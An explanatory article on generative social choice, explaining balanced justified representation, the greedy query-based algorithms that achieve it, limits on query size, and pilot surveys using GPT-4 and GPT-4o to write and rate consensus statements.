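# Generative Social Choice and Balanced Justified Representation

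## What is generative social choice, and what does balanced justified representation require?

Generative social choice is a method for making collective decisions when the possible outcomes are all the texts anyone could write, rather than a few options on a ballot. It combines social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, with large language models, which can write new options and predict what people would think of them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and developed it for one task, condensing many people's opinions into a few statements.

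The task arises whenever an institution asks the public an open-ended question. Suppose several hundred people write down what they think the law on abortion should be. Those who must act on the answers can't keep them all in mind, so they might want five short statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint, that reflect the answers in proportion. If three fifths of the people share one broad outlook, about three of the five statements should express it. Any competent summarizer, human or machine, can write five plausible statements, but it is harder to define "in proportion" exactly and to find a procedure guaranteed to meet that definition. Below, the n people are called *agents*, and the set of k statements that the procedure returns is called the *slate*.

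Seven authors posted "Generative Social Choice" in September 2023 and revised it in November 2023 and March 2025. It appeared at the 2024 Conference on Economics and Computation and, according to Harvard's publication list *Golz, Paul*, in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2026. The September 2023 version dealt only with yes-or-no approval and aimed to satisfy older fairness conditions. The first revision introduced balanced justified representation (BJR).

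### Statements as candidates

The older conditions come from the theory of committee elections. In an approval-based committee election, each of n voters marks as many candidates as they like, and a voting rule fills k seats. The simplest rule, approval voting, seats the k candidates with the most marks, which can shut out very large minorities. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a discussion where 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another. Every comment at the top of the list then comes from the first set.

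They had in mind platforms such as Polis, an open-source system where people submit comments and mark whether they agree with other people's. Taiwan's government has used it in preparing rules for ride-sharing. They observed that choosing a few comments to represent the whole discussion is the same problem as electing a committee, with comments as the candidates and agreement as approval. In these terms, Polis chooses its main list by plain approval voting. A second Polis procedure sorts participants into clusters and picks comments that distinguish each cluster from the others, but it does not guarantee fair representation.

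In real discussions, unlike textbook elections, people see only a fraction of the candidates. The Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing drew 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about ten of them. Halpern and colleagues therefore used earlier votes to decide which comments to show each newcomer. Their algorithm can find a representative selection from few votes, but it can only choose from comments that someone has submitted.

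### Two obstacles and a division of labour

Fish and colleagues see two obstacles to applying classical social choice to open-ended questions. The first is that a ballot fixes the alternatives in advance. They give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, though an intermediate arrangement might have had far more support. The second is that nobody has voted on a statement that hasn't been written yet, so a procedure that searches for new statements must predict from what people have already said how they would judge a new one. A language model can help with both, by drafting new statements and by predicting a person's judgment of them from that person's earlier answers.

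Fish and colleagues acknowledge that social choice theory and language models are an odd pairing, because social choice theorists want proofs and nobody can prove much about what a language model will write. They therefore first treat the model as an oracle that answers certain kinds of request perfectly, and prove that an algorithm with access to those answers always returns a fair slate. They then measure how close an actual model comes to answering perfectly.

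Two kinds of query are enough. A *discriminative query* asks how highly a given agent would rate a given statement. A *generative query* asks for the statement that maximizes the r-th highest rating within a given group of agents.

"Generative Social Choice" describes theorems of this sort as future-proof, because language models will get better at answering while the proofs stay the same. That is partly fair, but a theorem that assumes perfect answers doesn't limit how unfair a slate can become when the answers are somewhat wrong, as all answers from real models are.

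### From justified representation to the balanced version

Proportionality starts from the idea that if k seats serve n voters, n/k voters have a claim to one seat. With 100 people and five statements, that makes 20 people per statement. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill et al., 2014) turned this idea into a condition called *justified representation* (JR), which requires that whenever at least n/k voters approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a member of the committee. Many popular rules, including approval voting, fail even this seemingly modest requirement.

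JR is also too weak. Fish and colleagues show this with a standard example of three agents and three statements to choose, where 1 means that the agent approves the statement:

| | A | A′ | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slate {A, B, B′} satisfies JR, since every agent approves something on it. But two thirds of the agents get only one third of the statements, while the remaining agent gets the other two. Under JR, an agent who approves one statement on the slate has no further ground for complaint, however many others share that statement.

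BJR closes this gap by limiting how many agents one statement can represent. It also replaces approvals with *utilities*, numbers that measure how well a statement captures an agent's view. In practice, these are survey ratings. A slate satisfies BJR if every agent can be matched to one statement on the slate in a way that meets two requirements.

The matching must be balanced. Each statement gets n/k agents, rounded up or down where n/k is not a whole number.

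And the matching must leave no justified objection. An objection consists of a coalition S of agents, a statement α and a threshold θ such that

- S contains at least n/k agents,
- every agent in S gives α a utility of θ or more, and
- every agent in S gives their own matched statement a utility below θ.

Suppose 100 people rate statements from 0 to 6, and a slate has five statements. The slate fails if, for every balanced matching, there are 20 people who would all rate some statement α at, say, 5 or higher but who each rate their assigned statement at 4 or lower. The condition is demanding because α can be any text, including one that nobody has written, so no one can check a slate by going through a list of alternatives.

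In the three-agent example, n/k equals 1, so each statement must go to exactly one agent. The slate {A, B, B′} violates BJR because agents 1 and 2 cannot both have A. The other gets B or B′, with utility 0, and is a large enough coalition alone because A′ would give that agent a utility of 1. The slates {A, A′, B} and {A, A, B} both satisfy BJR, since a slate can contain the same statement twice when enough people share the view.

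BJR implies JR. Suppose a slate violates JR, so that n/k agents approve some common statement and none of them approves anything on the slate. Then every matching gives all of them utility 0, so they also have an objection under BJR with θ = 1. In the approval setting, the two conditions differ only because BJR requires the matching to be balanced. Without that requirement, one could match each agent to their favourite statement on the slate, and BJR would be equivalent to JR.

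With numerical ratings, the common threshold also assumes that a 5 from one person means the same as a 5 from another, but survey respondents often use scales differently. Only the order of the ratings matters, not the distance between them, so levels of 0, 1, 2 are equivalent to levels of 0, 10, 100.

### One person, one statement

Aziz and colleagues had already proposed a well-known remedy for the weakness of JR in the same paper. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) lets larger groups claim more than one seat. If a group is large enough for ℓ seats and its members approve ℓ candidates in common, at least one member must approve ℓ people on the committee. In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 2 are enough for two seats and share two statements, so EJR rules out {A, B, B′} as well.

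Fish and colleagues reject this remedy because of how it counts satisfaction. Under EJR an agent's utility is the sum over everything on the slate, so that two acceptable statements can outweigh one excellent one. Their second example has two agents and two statements to choose:

| | A1 | A2 | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A1 expresses agent 1's view precisely but has no value to agent 2, and A2 does the reverse. B and B′ are blander statements that both agents find acceptable. The slate {A1, A2} gives each agent a total utility of 3, while {B, B′} gives each a total of 4. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) sets out how EJR works for numerical utilities. For each set of statements that a coalition could claim, EJR adds up the lowest utility that any member assigns to each statement, and requires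 that at least one member get at least that total from the slate. The two agents together can claim B and B′, for a sum of 2 + 2 = 4. Neither gets more than 3 from {A1, A2}, so that slate violates EJR.

BJR, by contrast, is satisfied only by {A1, A2}. Since n/k is again 1, a single agent can object. Under {B, B′}, agent 1 gets a statement worth 2 and can object by pointing to A1, which is worth 3. No slate in this example satisfies both conditions, so anyone who uses ratings has to decide which kind of representation they want.

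*Generative Social Choice* bases its case for BJR on the purpose of a statement. It favors {A1, A2} because that pair keeps as much as possible of what is specific to each person's view. The survey in the November 2023 version asked people to what extent a statement captured their "full opinion", and a person who has one statement that does this has little use for another. The paper likens BJR to a 1995 proposal for elected assemblies by the political scientist B. L. Monroe, in which voters are divided into segments of equal size and each segment gets the representative closest to its preferences.

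This seems right for statements that each express a complete viewpoint, but less obviously right for the short comments on Polis, most of which make a single point. Someone who agrees with four such comments may well feel better represented by two of them on the list than by one, in which case it is natural to add them up.

Fish and colleagues also considered keeping EJR but counting only each agent's best statement on the slate. They found that this modified condition no longer excludes {A, B, B′} in the first example, because both members of the majority already have a statement they fully approve. If each person needs only one statement, their satisfaction doesn't show whether too many people share it. BJR accounts for this by requiring a balanced matching.

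Experience may have supported the same conclusion. In the September 2023 version, an algorithm designed to guarantee EJR tended to return many near-identical statements, even though the language model was instructed to avoid repetition. A paraphrase of a popular statement counts towards EJR as much as a new idea does.

### Where BJR stands among the older conditions

EJR is one of several conditions that extend JR. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) and Lackner and Skowron's textbook, *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), give the usual definitions for approval votes. In each row of the table, the group must have at least n/k voters for each seat it claims.

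| Condition | The group's claim | What the committee must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional justified representation (PJR) | ℓ seats; all members approve the same ℓ candidates | at least ℓ committee members with an approval from somebody in the group |
| Extended justified representation (EJR) | ℓ seats; all members approve the same ℓ candidates | one voter in the group approves at least ℓ committee members |
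| Full justified representation (FJR) | seats for a set T; each member approves at least β candidates in T | one voter in the group approves at least β committee members |
| Core stability | seats for any set T | one voter in the group approves at least as many committee members as candidates in T |

The conditions get stronger down the table. Core stability implies FJR, which implies EJR, which implies PJR, which implies JR. BJR also implies JR, but Fish and colleagues prove that it neither implies nor is implied by any of the other four, even when agents only approve or disapprove.

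For the first half of that claim, they use an example with six agents and a slate of four statements, so n/k is 1.5. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all approve statements A and A′, and agents 1 and 2 also approve A″. Agent 4 approves only B, agent 5 only C and agent 6 only D. For the slate {A″, B, C, D}, a balanced matching assigns one or two agents to each statement. One such matching assigns agents 1 and 2 to A″, agents 3 and 4 to B, agent 5 to C and agent 6 to D. Only agent 3 is matched to a statement they don't approve. BJR holds because a coalition needs at least 1.5 agents, which means two, and agent 3 has no one to object with.

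The same slate violates PJR. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are half of the population, so they are entitled to two of the four statements, and they all approve A and A′. But A″ is the only statement on the slate that any of them approves. Since EJR, FJR and core stability all imply PJR, the slate violates those as well. The example also shows that BJR can be satisfied even when an agent ends up with nothing, as long as too few others are in the same position.

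In the other direction, a slate can be core stable and still fail BJR. Suppose there are eight agents and again a slate of four statements, so n/k is 2. Agents 1 to 4 approve A, and agent 1 alone also approves A′. Agents 5 to 8 approve B, and agent 5 alone also approves B′. Every pair of agents also has a private statement that only those two approve. The slate {A, A′, B, B′} fails BJR because balance forces two agents onto A′ and two onto B′, so at least one agent in each of those pairs gets a statement they do not approve. These two agents share a private statement, and two agents are enough for a coalition. The slate is core stable because a breakaway group is entitled to only one statement for every two members, while each member would need at least two approved statements to be better off. The proposed statements would then need an average of at least four supporters each inside the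 group. No statement has more than four supporters, and only A and B have that many. Their supporters include agents 1 and 5, who already have two approved statements and would need three.

When Fish and colleagues last revised the paper, nobody knew whether the rival requirement, core stability, can always be met by an ordinary committee, in which no candidate can sit twice. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, have since proved that it can. The language model GPT-6 Astra found the proof in a long interactive session with them. Their paper also gives an efficient algorithm for finding a stable committee, but the algorithm tries swaps between committee members and the remaining candidates, so it needs a list of candidates. In generative social choice the candidates are all possible texts, which are too many to go through.

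### Why the coalition needs a common threshold

The threshold θ is the least intuitive part of BJR, but Fish and colleagues show that in some cases no slate can meet a simpler, stronger condition without it. That condition, which they call the *balanced unit-demand core*, lets n/k agents object whenever they all strictly prefer some other statement to the ones they have.

Their example has two camps of three agents each and a slate of three statements, so n/k is 2. The first camp looks like this:

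| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The second camp is a copy of the first with three statements of its own, and neither camp gets any utility from the other's statements. The slate has only three statements, so at least one camp gets at most one of its own. Suppose this is the first camp and its statement is A. Then agents 2 and 3 would both prefer B. Agent 2's utility would rise from at most 1 to 2, and agent 3's from 0 to 1. If the statement is B or C instead, the same objection arises with the agents and statements shifted around the cycle. Every possible slate therefore faces an objection of this kind.

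The common threshold blocks this objection. Under BJR, agents 2 and 3 can object together only if both rate B at θ or more. Agent 3 rates B at only 1, so θ can be at most 1. But if agent 2 is matched to A, that agent already has a statement worth 1, which is not below the threshold. A slate with A for the first camp and two statements for the second can therefore satisfy BJR. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) had already used the same device to extend EJR and FJR to numerical utilities without making them impossible to satisfy.

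With this threshold, a BJR slate always exists, and a simple greedy algorithm finds one if it gets perfect answers to its queries. But the threshold also makes BJR disregard some complaints that look reasonable. Agents 2 and 3 would both be better off with B, and there are enough of them to deserve a statement, but one of them is already too well off for the complaint to count.

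## How do the two queries produce a fair slate, and when can they not?

The greedy algorithm that finds a BJR slate starts with very little information. Its only inputs are the list of agents and the number k, not the statements or the ratings. Two queries supply those, and Fish and colleagues define them as follows:

- DISC(i, α) returns agent i's utility for statement α.
- t-GEN(S, r) takes a group S of at most t agents and a whole number r no larger than the group. Out of all possible statements, it returns the one whose r-th highest utility within S is as large as possible. If several statements tie, it may return any of them.

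Without a limit on the size of the group, the generative query is simply GEN(S, r).

The number r determines how many members of the group the statement has to please. If r equals |S|, the size of the group, the r-th highest rating is the lowest one, so the query looks for the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible. If r is 1, only the highest rating counts, so a statement that one agent loves and everyone else rejects is a perfect answer.

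### Process 1

The paper's algorithm, Process 1, builds the slate one statement at a time. Suppose for now that n/k is a whole number, and let S be the set of agents who do not yet have a statement, which at the start is everyone.

1. Query GEN(S, n/k) and add the resulting statement α to the slate.
2. Query DISC(i, α) for every agent i in S.
3. Match the n/k agents with the highest utilities to α, and remove them from S.
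4. Repeat until the slate has k statements.

If n/k is not a whole number, the generative query uses n/k rounded up, and some rounds remove one more agent than others. With 102 agents and five statements, the first two rounds remove 21 agents each and the other three remove 20 each.

As an illustration, take four agents who rate three possible statements from 0 to 6, with two statements to choose:

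| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Here n/k is 2, so the first query looks for the statement whose second-highest rating is greatest. That rating is 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so A goes on the slate, and agents 1 and 2 are assigned to it and removed. Among agents 3 and 4, the second-highest rating is 0 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so B completes the slate. Every agent ends up with a statement they rate at 4 or higher.

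GEN(S, 4) would have picked C, the only statement that nobody rates below 3. But any slate with C violates BJR in this example, because it lacks A or B. If it lacks A, agents 1 and 2 can object, because they both rate A at 5 or higher and rate nothing on the slate above 3. If it lacks B, agents 3 and 4 can object in the same way.

Process 1 generalizes Greedy Approval Voting, which Aziz and colleagues had shown to satisfy JR for a fixed list of candidates. It also resembles an older greedy method for Monroe's kind of representation, which picks the candidate with the highest total rating from n/k voters. Process 1 uses the rating of the least satisfied of the n/k agents instead of the total, which suits BJR because every member of a coalition has to reach the threshold. For 100 agents and five statements, Process 1 needs only five generative queries and at most 300 discriminative ones.

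### Why the slate satisfies BJR

Process 1 always satisfies BJR (Theorem 2 in the paper). The proof matches each agent to the statement they left with, which gives every statement an equal share of the agents. Now suppose that all members of some coalition of at least n/k agents rate a statement β at θ or higher. Every agent leaves at some point, so there is a first round in which a member of the coalition leaves.

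When that round begins, the whole coalition is still there, so at least n/k of the remaining agents rate β at θ or higher. The query returns a statement α whose (n/k)-th highest rating is at least as high as any other statement's, so at least n/k of the remaining agents also rate α at θ or higher. The n/k agents who rate α highest then leave, and the coalition member is one of them. That member therefore rates their own statement, α, at θ or higher. The coalition has no valid objection, because an objection requires every member to rate their own statement below θ.

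The generative query carries most of the burden in this proof, since a single answer stands in for a search through every possible β.

The proof guarantees protection for only one member of each coalition. Once that agent has left, the others may be too few to claim a statement, and later rounds may serve them badly. The last round contains the agents who did not rate any earlier statement highly enough to leave with it. They may have little else in common, so even the best statement for them as a group can be a poor one. Theorem 2 also assumes perfect answers to both queries. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) relaxes this assumption.

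### How many people fit into one query

The first generative query in Process 1 covers all n agents, so a language model needs enough information about each of them in its prompt to predict how they would judge any statement. Fish and colleagues estimate that this can easily take hundreds of tokens (word fragments) per agent. The model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, therefore limits how many people a query can cover. The window was 32,000 tokens in the first pilot, on opinions about chatbot personalization (reported in the November 2023 version of the paper), and 128,000 tokens in the second, on abortion policy (reported in the March 2025 version).

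Context windows have since grown to about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for that model, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of 1 million for Anthropic's model of November 2026. At 500 tokens per agent, 32,000 tokens are enough for 64 agents, 128,000 for 256, and 922,000 for about 1,800.

A survey of several hundred people now fits easily into one prompt, but the model may not use such a long prompt well. Fish and colleagues noted in 2023 that the long-context models of the time struggled to do so. A city that consulted 50,000 residents would still need 25 million tokens, so at that scale it matters whether a process can guarantee BJR with queries that each cover only a fraction of the agents.

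### What small queries cannot guarantee

Proposition 3 shows that no process can guarantee BJR, or even JR, if each query covers at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) agents, however many queries it makes. For 100 agents and five statements, this limit is 16 agents.

The proof constructs a case where the queries can miss a popular statement. Suppose that all 100 agents approve one statement, but that for every group of up to 16 agents there is also a statement that exactly those agents approve. A query on such a group can correctly return the group's narrow statement, because everyone in the group approves it and the opinions of outsiders don't count. The popular statement may then never come up, and the process cannot ask how agents would rate a statement it has never received. In that case, the slate consists of five narrow statements with at most 80 supporters in total. This leaves at least 20 agents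 who approve nothing on the slate but all approve the popular statement, so the slate violates JR.

Slightly larger queries are enough in principle. Proposition 4 shows that a process can guarantee BJR with queries on n/k agents, here 20. This process modifies Process 1 by replacing each large query with one query for every possible group of 20 remaining agents. Each query looks for the statement with the highest minimum utility in its group, and discriminative queries then identify the best of the results. This works because the right answer to the large query is also a best possible statement for the 20 agents who like it most, and one of the small queries covers exactly those 20. But the first round alone would take about 5 × 10²⁰ queries. Neither proposition covers queries on 17 to 19 agents.

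Theorem 5 shows that, in general, even a cleverer process could not get by with far fewer queries. Any process that guarantees BJR for a slate of k statements with queries on n/8 agents needs at least (2/k)e^(n/(12k)) of them. This bound adds something new from seven statements upwards. For five statements, Proposition 3 is already stricter, since it shows that no number of queries on up to 16% of the agents is enough, and n/8 is only 12.5%. With eight statements, n/8 equals n/k, the query size in Proposition 4, and the bound rises from about 5,500 queries for 960 agents to about 121 million for 1,920.

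The case of 960 agents and eight statements also shows how the proof works. Each agent gets one of four colours at random, so each colour has about 240 agents. Each colour has a popular statement that exactly its members approve, and every group of 60 agents has narrow statements that only its members approve. A query on 120 agents will include about 30 of each colour. Those 30 would approve their colour's popular statement, but 60 of the 120 would approve a narrow one, so the query returns a narrow one. It can return a popular statement only if the 120 agents include at least 60 of one colour, twice the expected number. For any given colour, the chance of that is at most about 1 in 22,000.

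Fewer than about 5,500 queries may therefore return only narrow statements. Eight of these cover at most 480 agents, leaving at least 480 uncovered. The uncovered agents have only four colours, so at least 120 of them share one, which is enough to claim that colour's popular statement.

This construction is more robust than the one for Proposition 3, where the query fails to return the popular statement only because ties are broken against it. Here the query returns a statement with the most approvals in the group, and the process still fails. The random colours are necessary because for any fixed assignment, some process would happen to query the right groups. The proof shows that for every process with too few queries, some assignment makes it fail.

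### Sampling when opinions have structure

Both constructions need an enormous number of narrow statements, one for every group of a certain size, however little its members have in common. Fish and colleagues consider this highly implausible for real populations. They make the point precise using the *VC dimension*, a measure of complexity from machine learning theory.

A statement and a threshold divide the agents into those who rate the statement at or above the threshold and those who rate it below. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of possible agents in which each of the 2^d subsets consists of exactly those who rate some statement at or above some threshold.

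Suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right and people rate a statement higher the closer it is to their own position. For two people, a statement can appeal to both, to neither, or to either one alone. But with three people, no statement can appeal to the outer two without also appealing to the middle one, so d is 2. Real people at opposite extremes sometimes agree, for instance in rejecting a compromise, so the true d is presumably higher.

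Fish and colleagues give an example in which agents and statements are points in a space with three dimensions: socially conservative or liberal, fiscally conservative or liberal, and religious or secular. An agent's utility for a statement falls with the distance between them. The agents whose utility is above a threshold are therefore those inside a sphere around the statement, and d is 4. In the construction behind Proposition 3, d is at least 16 for 100 agents and grows with the population. A word limit on statements makes d finite, because dividing a large enough group of agents in every possible way would take more different texts than the limit allows. This bounds d at about 20 per word, or roughly 1,000 for statements of 50 words.

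Process 2 uses this structure by running the generative query on a random sample. In each round it draws a new sample from all n agents, drops those who already have a statement, and runs the query on the rest. Discriminative queries still go to every remaining agent, but each query concerns only one person, so the context window doesn't limit them.

Because samples are inexact, Process 2 leaves a margin for error. For a slate of five statements, the sample must be large enough that, for every statement and threshold at once, the share of supporters in the sample is within one percentage point of their share in the population. The generative query then uses an r of 19% of the sample, and each round removes 18% of the population instead of 20%. Suppose that no member of a coalition of 20% has been removed yet, and that all its members rate some statement at θ or higher. At least 19% of the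 sample then rate that statement at θ or higher, so the query must return a statement that at least 19% of the sample rate that high. At least 18% of the population therefore rate the returned statement at θ or higher, including everyone removed in that round. The rest of the argument is the same as for Theorem 2.

After five rounds of 18%, a tenth of the agents are left over, and in general up to n/(2k) can be. The proof then assigns them to statements that have fewer than their equal share of agents, whether or not those statements suit them. This cannot break BJR, because the leftover agents are too few to form a coalition on their own, so every coalition includes somebody who was assigned in an earlier round. But in a consultation of 100,000 people, 10,000 could end up matched to a statement they reject.

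By Theorem 6, Process 2 satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample size is a sufficiently large constant times k⁴(d + log(k/δ)). The process requires only an upper bound on d, not knowledge of how opinions are structured. The formula does not include the number of agents, so the same sample size would work for a town or a country. Fish and colleagues conclude that the method can scale to a national audience even with a limited context window.

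However, the required sample is very large. In the three-dimensional example, with five statements and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives more than 12,000 agents times the unstated constant. At 500 tokens each, even 12,000 agents would take 6 million tokens, about six times what current context windows allow. In the appendix to the March 2025 version, the constant is 16 × C, with no value given for C, but one step of the proof works in general only if C is at least 32, which would put the sample above 6 million agents. Process 2 also queries everyone unless the population is more than twice the sample size, so it would start sampling only above 12 million people.

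The factor k⁴ comes from the agents left over. Each round leaves some agents behind to allow for sampling error, and their total after k rounds must be below n/k, so the error permitted in each round must shrink in proportion to 1/k². Halving the error of a sample takes four times as many people, so the sample grows with k⁴. Going from five statements to ten makes the sample at least 16 times as large. An opinion poll needs nearly 10,000 respondents to measure one percentage to within a point with 95% confidence, and Process 2 needs that precision for all statements at once.

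Bounds of this kind usually overstate the sample needed, so a far smaller sample may well be enough in practice, but Theorem 6 does not prove this. Its guarantee is useful only for very large populations and with context windows much longer than today's. For groups of up to about 1,800 people, today's context windows are already long enough to make sampling unnecessary.

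## How well did it work with real language models and real people?

Fish and colleagues ran Process 1 on two surveys of 100 US residents each, few enough for one generative query to cover everyone. The first pilot, on chatbot personalization, used GPT-4 and appears in version 2 of the paper (November 2023). The second, on abortion policy, used GPT-4o in August 2024 and replaces the first in version 3 (March 2025).

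Both pilots use the same design. A *generation sample* of 100 people writes down its opinions, which the process turns into a slate of five statements. A *validation sample* of 100 other people then rates the statements. The generation sample never sees the slate, so the ratings show how well the statements represent new people from the same population.

### The first pilot: chatbot personalization

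OpenAI partly funded the work through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The topic, which OpenAI had itself raised, was how far an assistant like ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes. Participants discussed the trade-offs, gave two scenarios of their own, and then wrote the rules they would impose on every chatbot company. In the survey, they were asked to stress rules that others might not have thought of or might disagree with.

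GPT-4 was instructed to argue for one specific view rather than summarize all of them. Each statement had to name the most important rule for personalization, give a reason and add an example, in 50 words or fewer. Four of the five statements on the final slate stress privacy or the user's control.

In version 2, Fish and colleagues report matching 20 members of the validation sample to each statement. Of the 100 people, 75 felt that their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and another 18 "mostly". Nobody rated another statement on the slate above the one they were matched to.

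These ratings leave very little room for an objection under BJR. A coalition needs 20 people, and only seven gave a rating below "mostly". The common threshold would therefore have to be "perfectly", and 20 of the 25 people who gave a lower rating would have to find one text that captured all of them perfectly.

The result is weaker evidence about Process 1, because the first pilot had no comparison slate. Few people object to privacy, and perhaps any five sensible statements about it would have scored well. The four similar statements also make the matching easy, since someone who likes one will probably like the other three.

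Fish and colleagues defend the repetition in version 2 by pointing out that 72 of 100 participants had raised these themes. At 20 people per statement, 72 people have a claim to 3.6 statements, so four is about right. Their case is also stronger because so many people brought up privacy or control in a survey that asked for less obvious rules. But the statements describe privacy as the most important rule, and a participant could mention it without believing that. Someone who wrote one line about data security and a page about misinformation would still count among the 72. A policymaker who reads the slate also learns that most people care about privacy, but not much about where they disagree.

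### How a language model answers the queries

Version 3 describes the queries that Fish and colleagues built for the second pilot. In the simpler one, the discriminative query, GPT-4o receives a participant's written answers, their ratings of several example statements and their reasons for those ratings. It then predicts how the participant would rate a new statement on a scale from 0 to 6.

The answer is a single digit, and the model assigns a probability to each possible digit. The query returns the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities, so if GPT-4o assigns 50% each to 4 and 5, the predicted rating is 4.5. Fractional ratings make ties rarer when Process 1 selects the 20 people who leave with a statement.

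The generative query gave them more trouble. They first tried a single prompt with summaries of everybody's opinions, but GPT-4o did not manage to maximize the r-th highest rating, and its statements did not seem to respond enough to the value of r. The task has two parts: finding r people who could agree on something, and writing a statement that all of them would accept. GPT-4o did well at the writing but struggled to find the people, even when the prompt took it through the two parts in order. Fish and colleagues therefore gave the search to a clustering algorithm. In each round, the query works as follows:

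1. GPT-4o has already condensed each participant's answers into bullet points. It takes 50 of these points, drawn at random from all participants, and rates from 1 to 7 how well each one fits each person. Every participant thus becomes a point in a space with 50 dimensions.
2. The clustering algorithm divides the remaining participants into groups of 20 who lie close together. It also forms two groups of five and two groups of ten, each around a randomly chosen person.
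3. For each group, GPT-4o lists the common themes and the disagreements, and then writes a statement in the voice of one imaginary person. Its instructions are to please the least satisfied member of the group.
4. Discriminative queries predict how all remaining participants would rate each new statement. The statement with the highest 20th-highest rating goes on the slate. Unused statements from earlier rounds compete as well.

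The smaller groups are there because five or ten like-minded people may agree on something more specific than 20 can. Two of the five statements on the final slate came from groups of ten, and the other three from groups of 20.

The recipe above takes far more work than Process 1 would need with perfect answers, because it produces up to 35 statements over five rounds and needs up to 2,300 predicted ratings to choose among them. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that so many calls make the approach too slow for a chatbot that has to consult simulated people before each reply. The delay matters little for a public consultation that already takes days.

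### How accurate are the predicted ratings?

Participants in the second pilot's generation sample each rated five example statements. Fish and colleagues hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o predict it from the rest. Over 500 predictions, the mean error was 0.93 points on the seven-level scale.

Process 1 uses only the order of the ratings, so Generative Social Choice also reports how often GPT-4o ordered a pair of predictions correctly when the true ratings differed. It did so for 86.7% of pairs, while always predicting the same number would score 50%. Most of the mistakes were on ratings only one level apart. For pairs of people rating the same statement, the figure was 83.3%. This is probably the most relevant number, because in every round Process 1 ranks the remaining people by how much they like one statement.

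A low average error alone would have been weak evidence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality traits often came close on average simply by staying near what is typical of people in general. The 83.3% figure is better evidence, because a model that predicted the same typical rating for everyone would also score 50% on that measure.

Even so, the test may have been easy. The five example statements take clearly different positions, from leaving the decision to a woman and her doctor to a general ban, and the survey had asked participants directly whether abortion should be legal. Most of a participant's ratings can be guessed from their answer to that question. Three of the five statements on the final slate are nearly identical, and the test does not show whether GPT-4o can predict which of them a particular supporter of legal abortion would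 prefer.

Later research on predicting individuals has had mixed results. The best-known results come from Park and colleagues, who simulated 1,052 Americans and tried to reproduce their answers to a large social survey. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that simulations based on interviews were 83% as accurate as the people themselves were when they repeated the survey two weeks later. Adding survey answers raised this to 86%, but demographic data alone reached 74%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a similar figure, about 88%, for simulations built from more than 500 answers per person.

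*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Detailed personal data did not make predictions significantly more accurate than demographics did, and random answers scored 0.629 on the accuracy measure. The detailed data did improve the correlation between predicted and real answers, though the correlation remained modest. New questions seem to be harder still. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a model trained on a long-running US survey filled in missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. A newly written statement is a question of that kind, although the discriminative query can use the person's ratings of similar statements.

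The closest match to the discriminative query is an experiment in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). Each of 4,500 people wrote an opinion on a public issue and then rated how well a summary represented it. Language models that saw the same opinion and summary gave ratings that correlated with the human ones at only about 0.30 to 0.35. These models saw one short opinion and no earlier ratings, which is much less information than GPT-4o had in the second pilot. The summaries also covered many people's views, so a typical reader would find some of their own opinion in any of them. The low correlations don't contradict the 86.7% figure, but they suggest that it depends on long answers, example ratings and a topic on which people divide clearly. A small model trained on such human ratings did better than the general-purpose models, with an average correlation of about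 0.48.

### How good are the generated statements?

Nobody can compute the best possible statement for a group, so Fish and colleagues compared GPT-4o's statements with ones that participants had written. They drew 1,000 random groups of four from the generation sample and had GPT-4o write a statement for each. They scored each statement by the lowest rating it was predicted to get from anyone in the group. The generated statement beat all four human ones in 61.1% of groups, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than theirs. The best of four generated statements beat all four human ones in 79.0% of groups.

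This setup follows Bakker and colleagues (2022), who in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans With Diverse Preferences* trained a model to write consensus statements for groups of up to five people. Both teams compared each person's average rating of generated statements with their average rating of their peers' statements. The generated statements were rated higher 87.2% of the time in version 3 and 78% of the time in the earlier work.

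The two numbers are hard to compare, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. Bakker and colleagues asked real people for their ratings, while the 87.2% comes from GPT-4o's predictions of what people would say. Real ratings are noisier and can reveal mistakes that don't show up in predictions. But Bakker and colleagues used the best of 16 attempts each time and covered many policy questions in less detail.

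All the version 3 figures for generated statements have this weakness, because GPT-4o both wrote the statements and predicted the ratings. The rise from 61.1% to 79.0% calls for particular caution, because the same predictions were used to choose the best of four statements and then to evaluate it. This favours statements whose predicted ratings happen to be too high.

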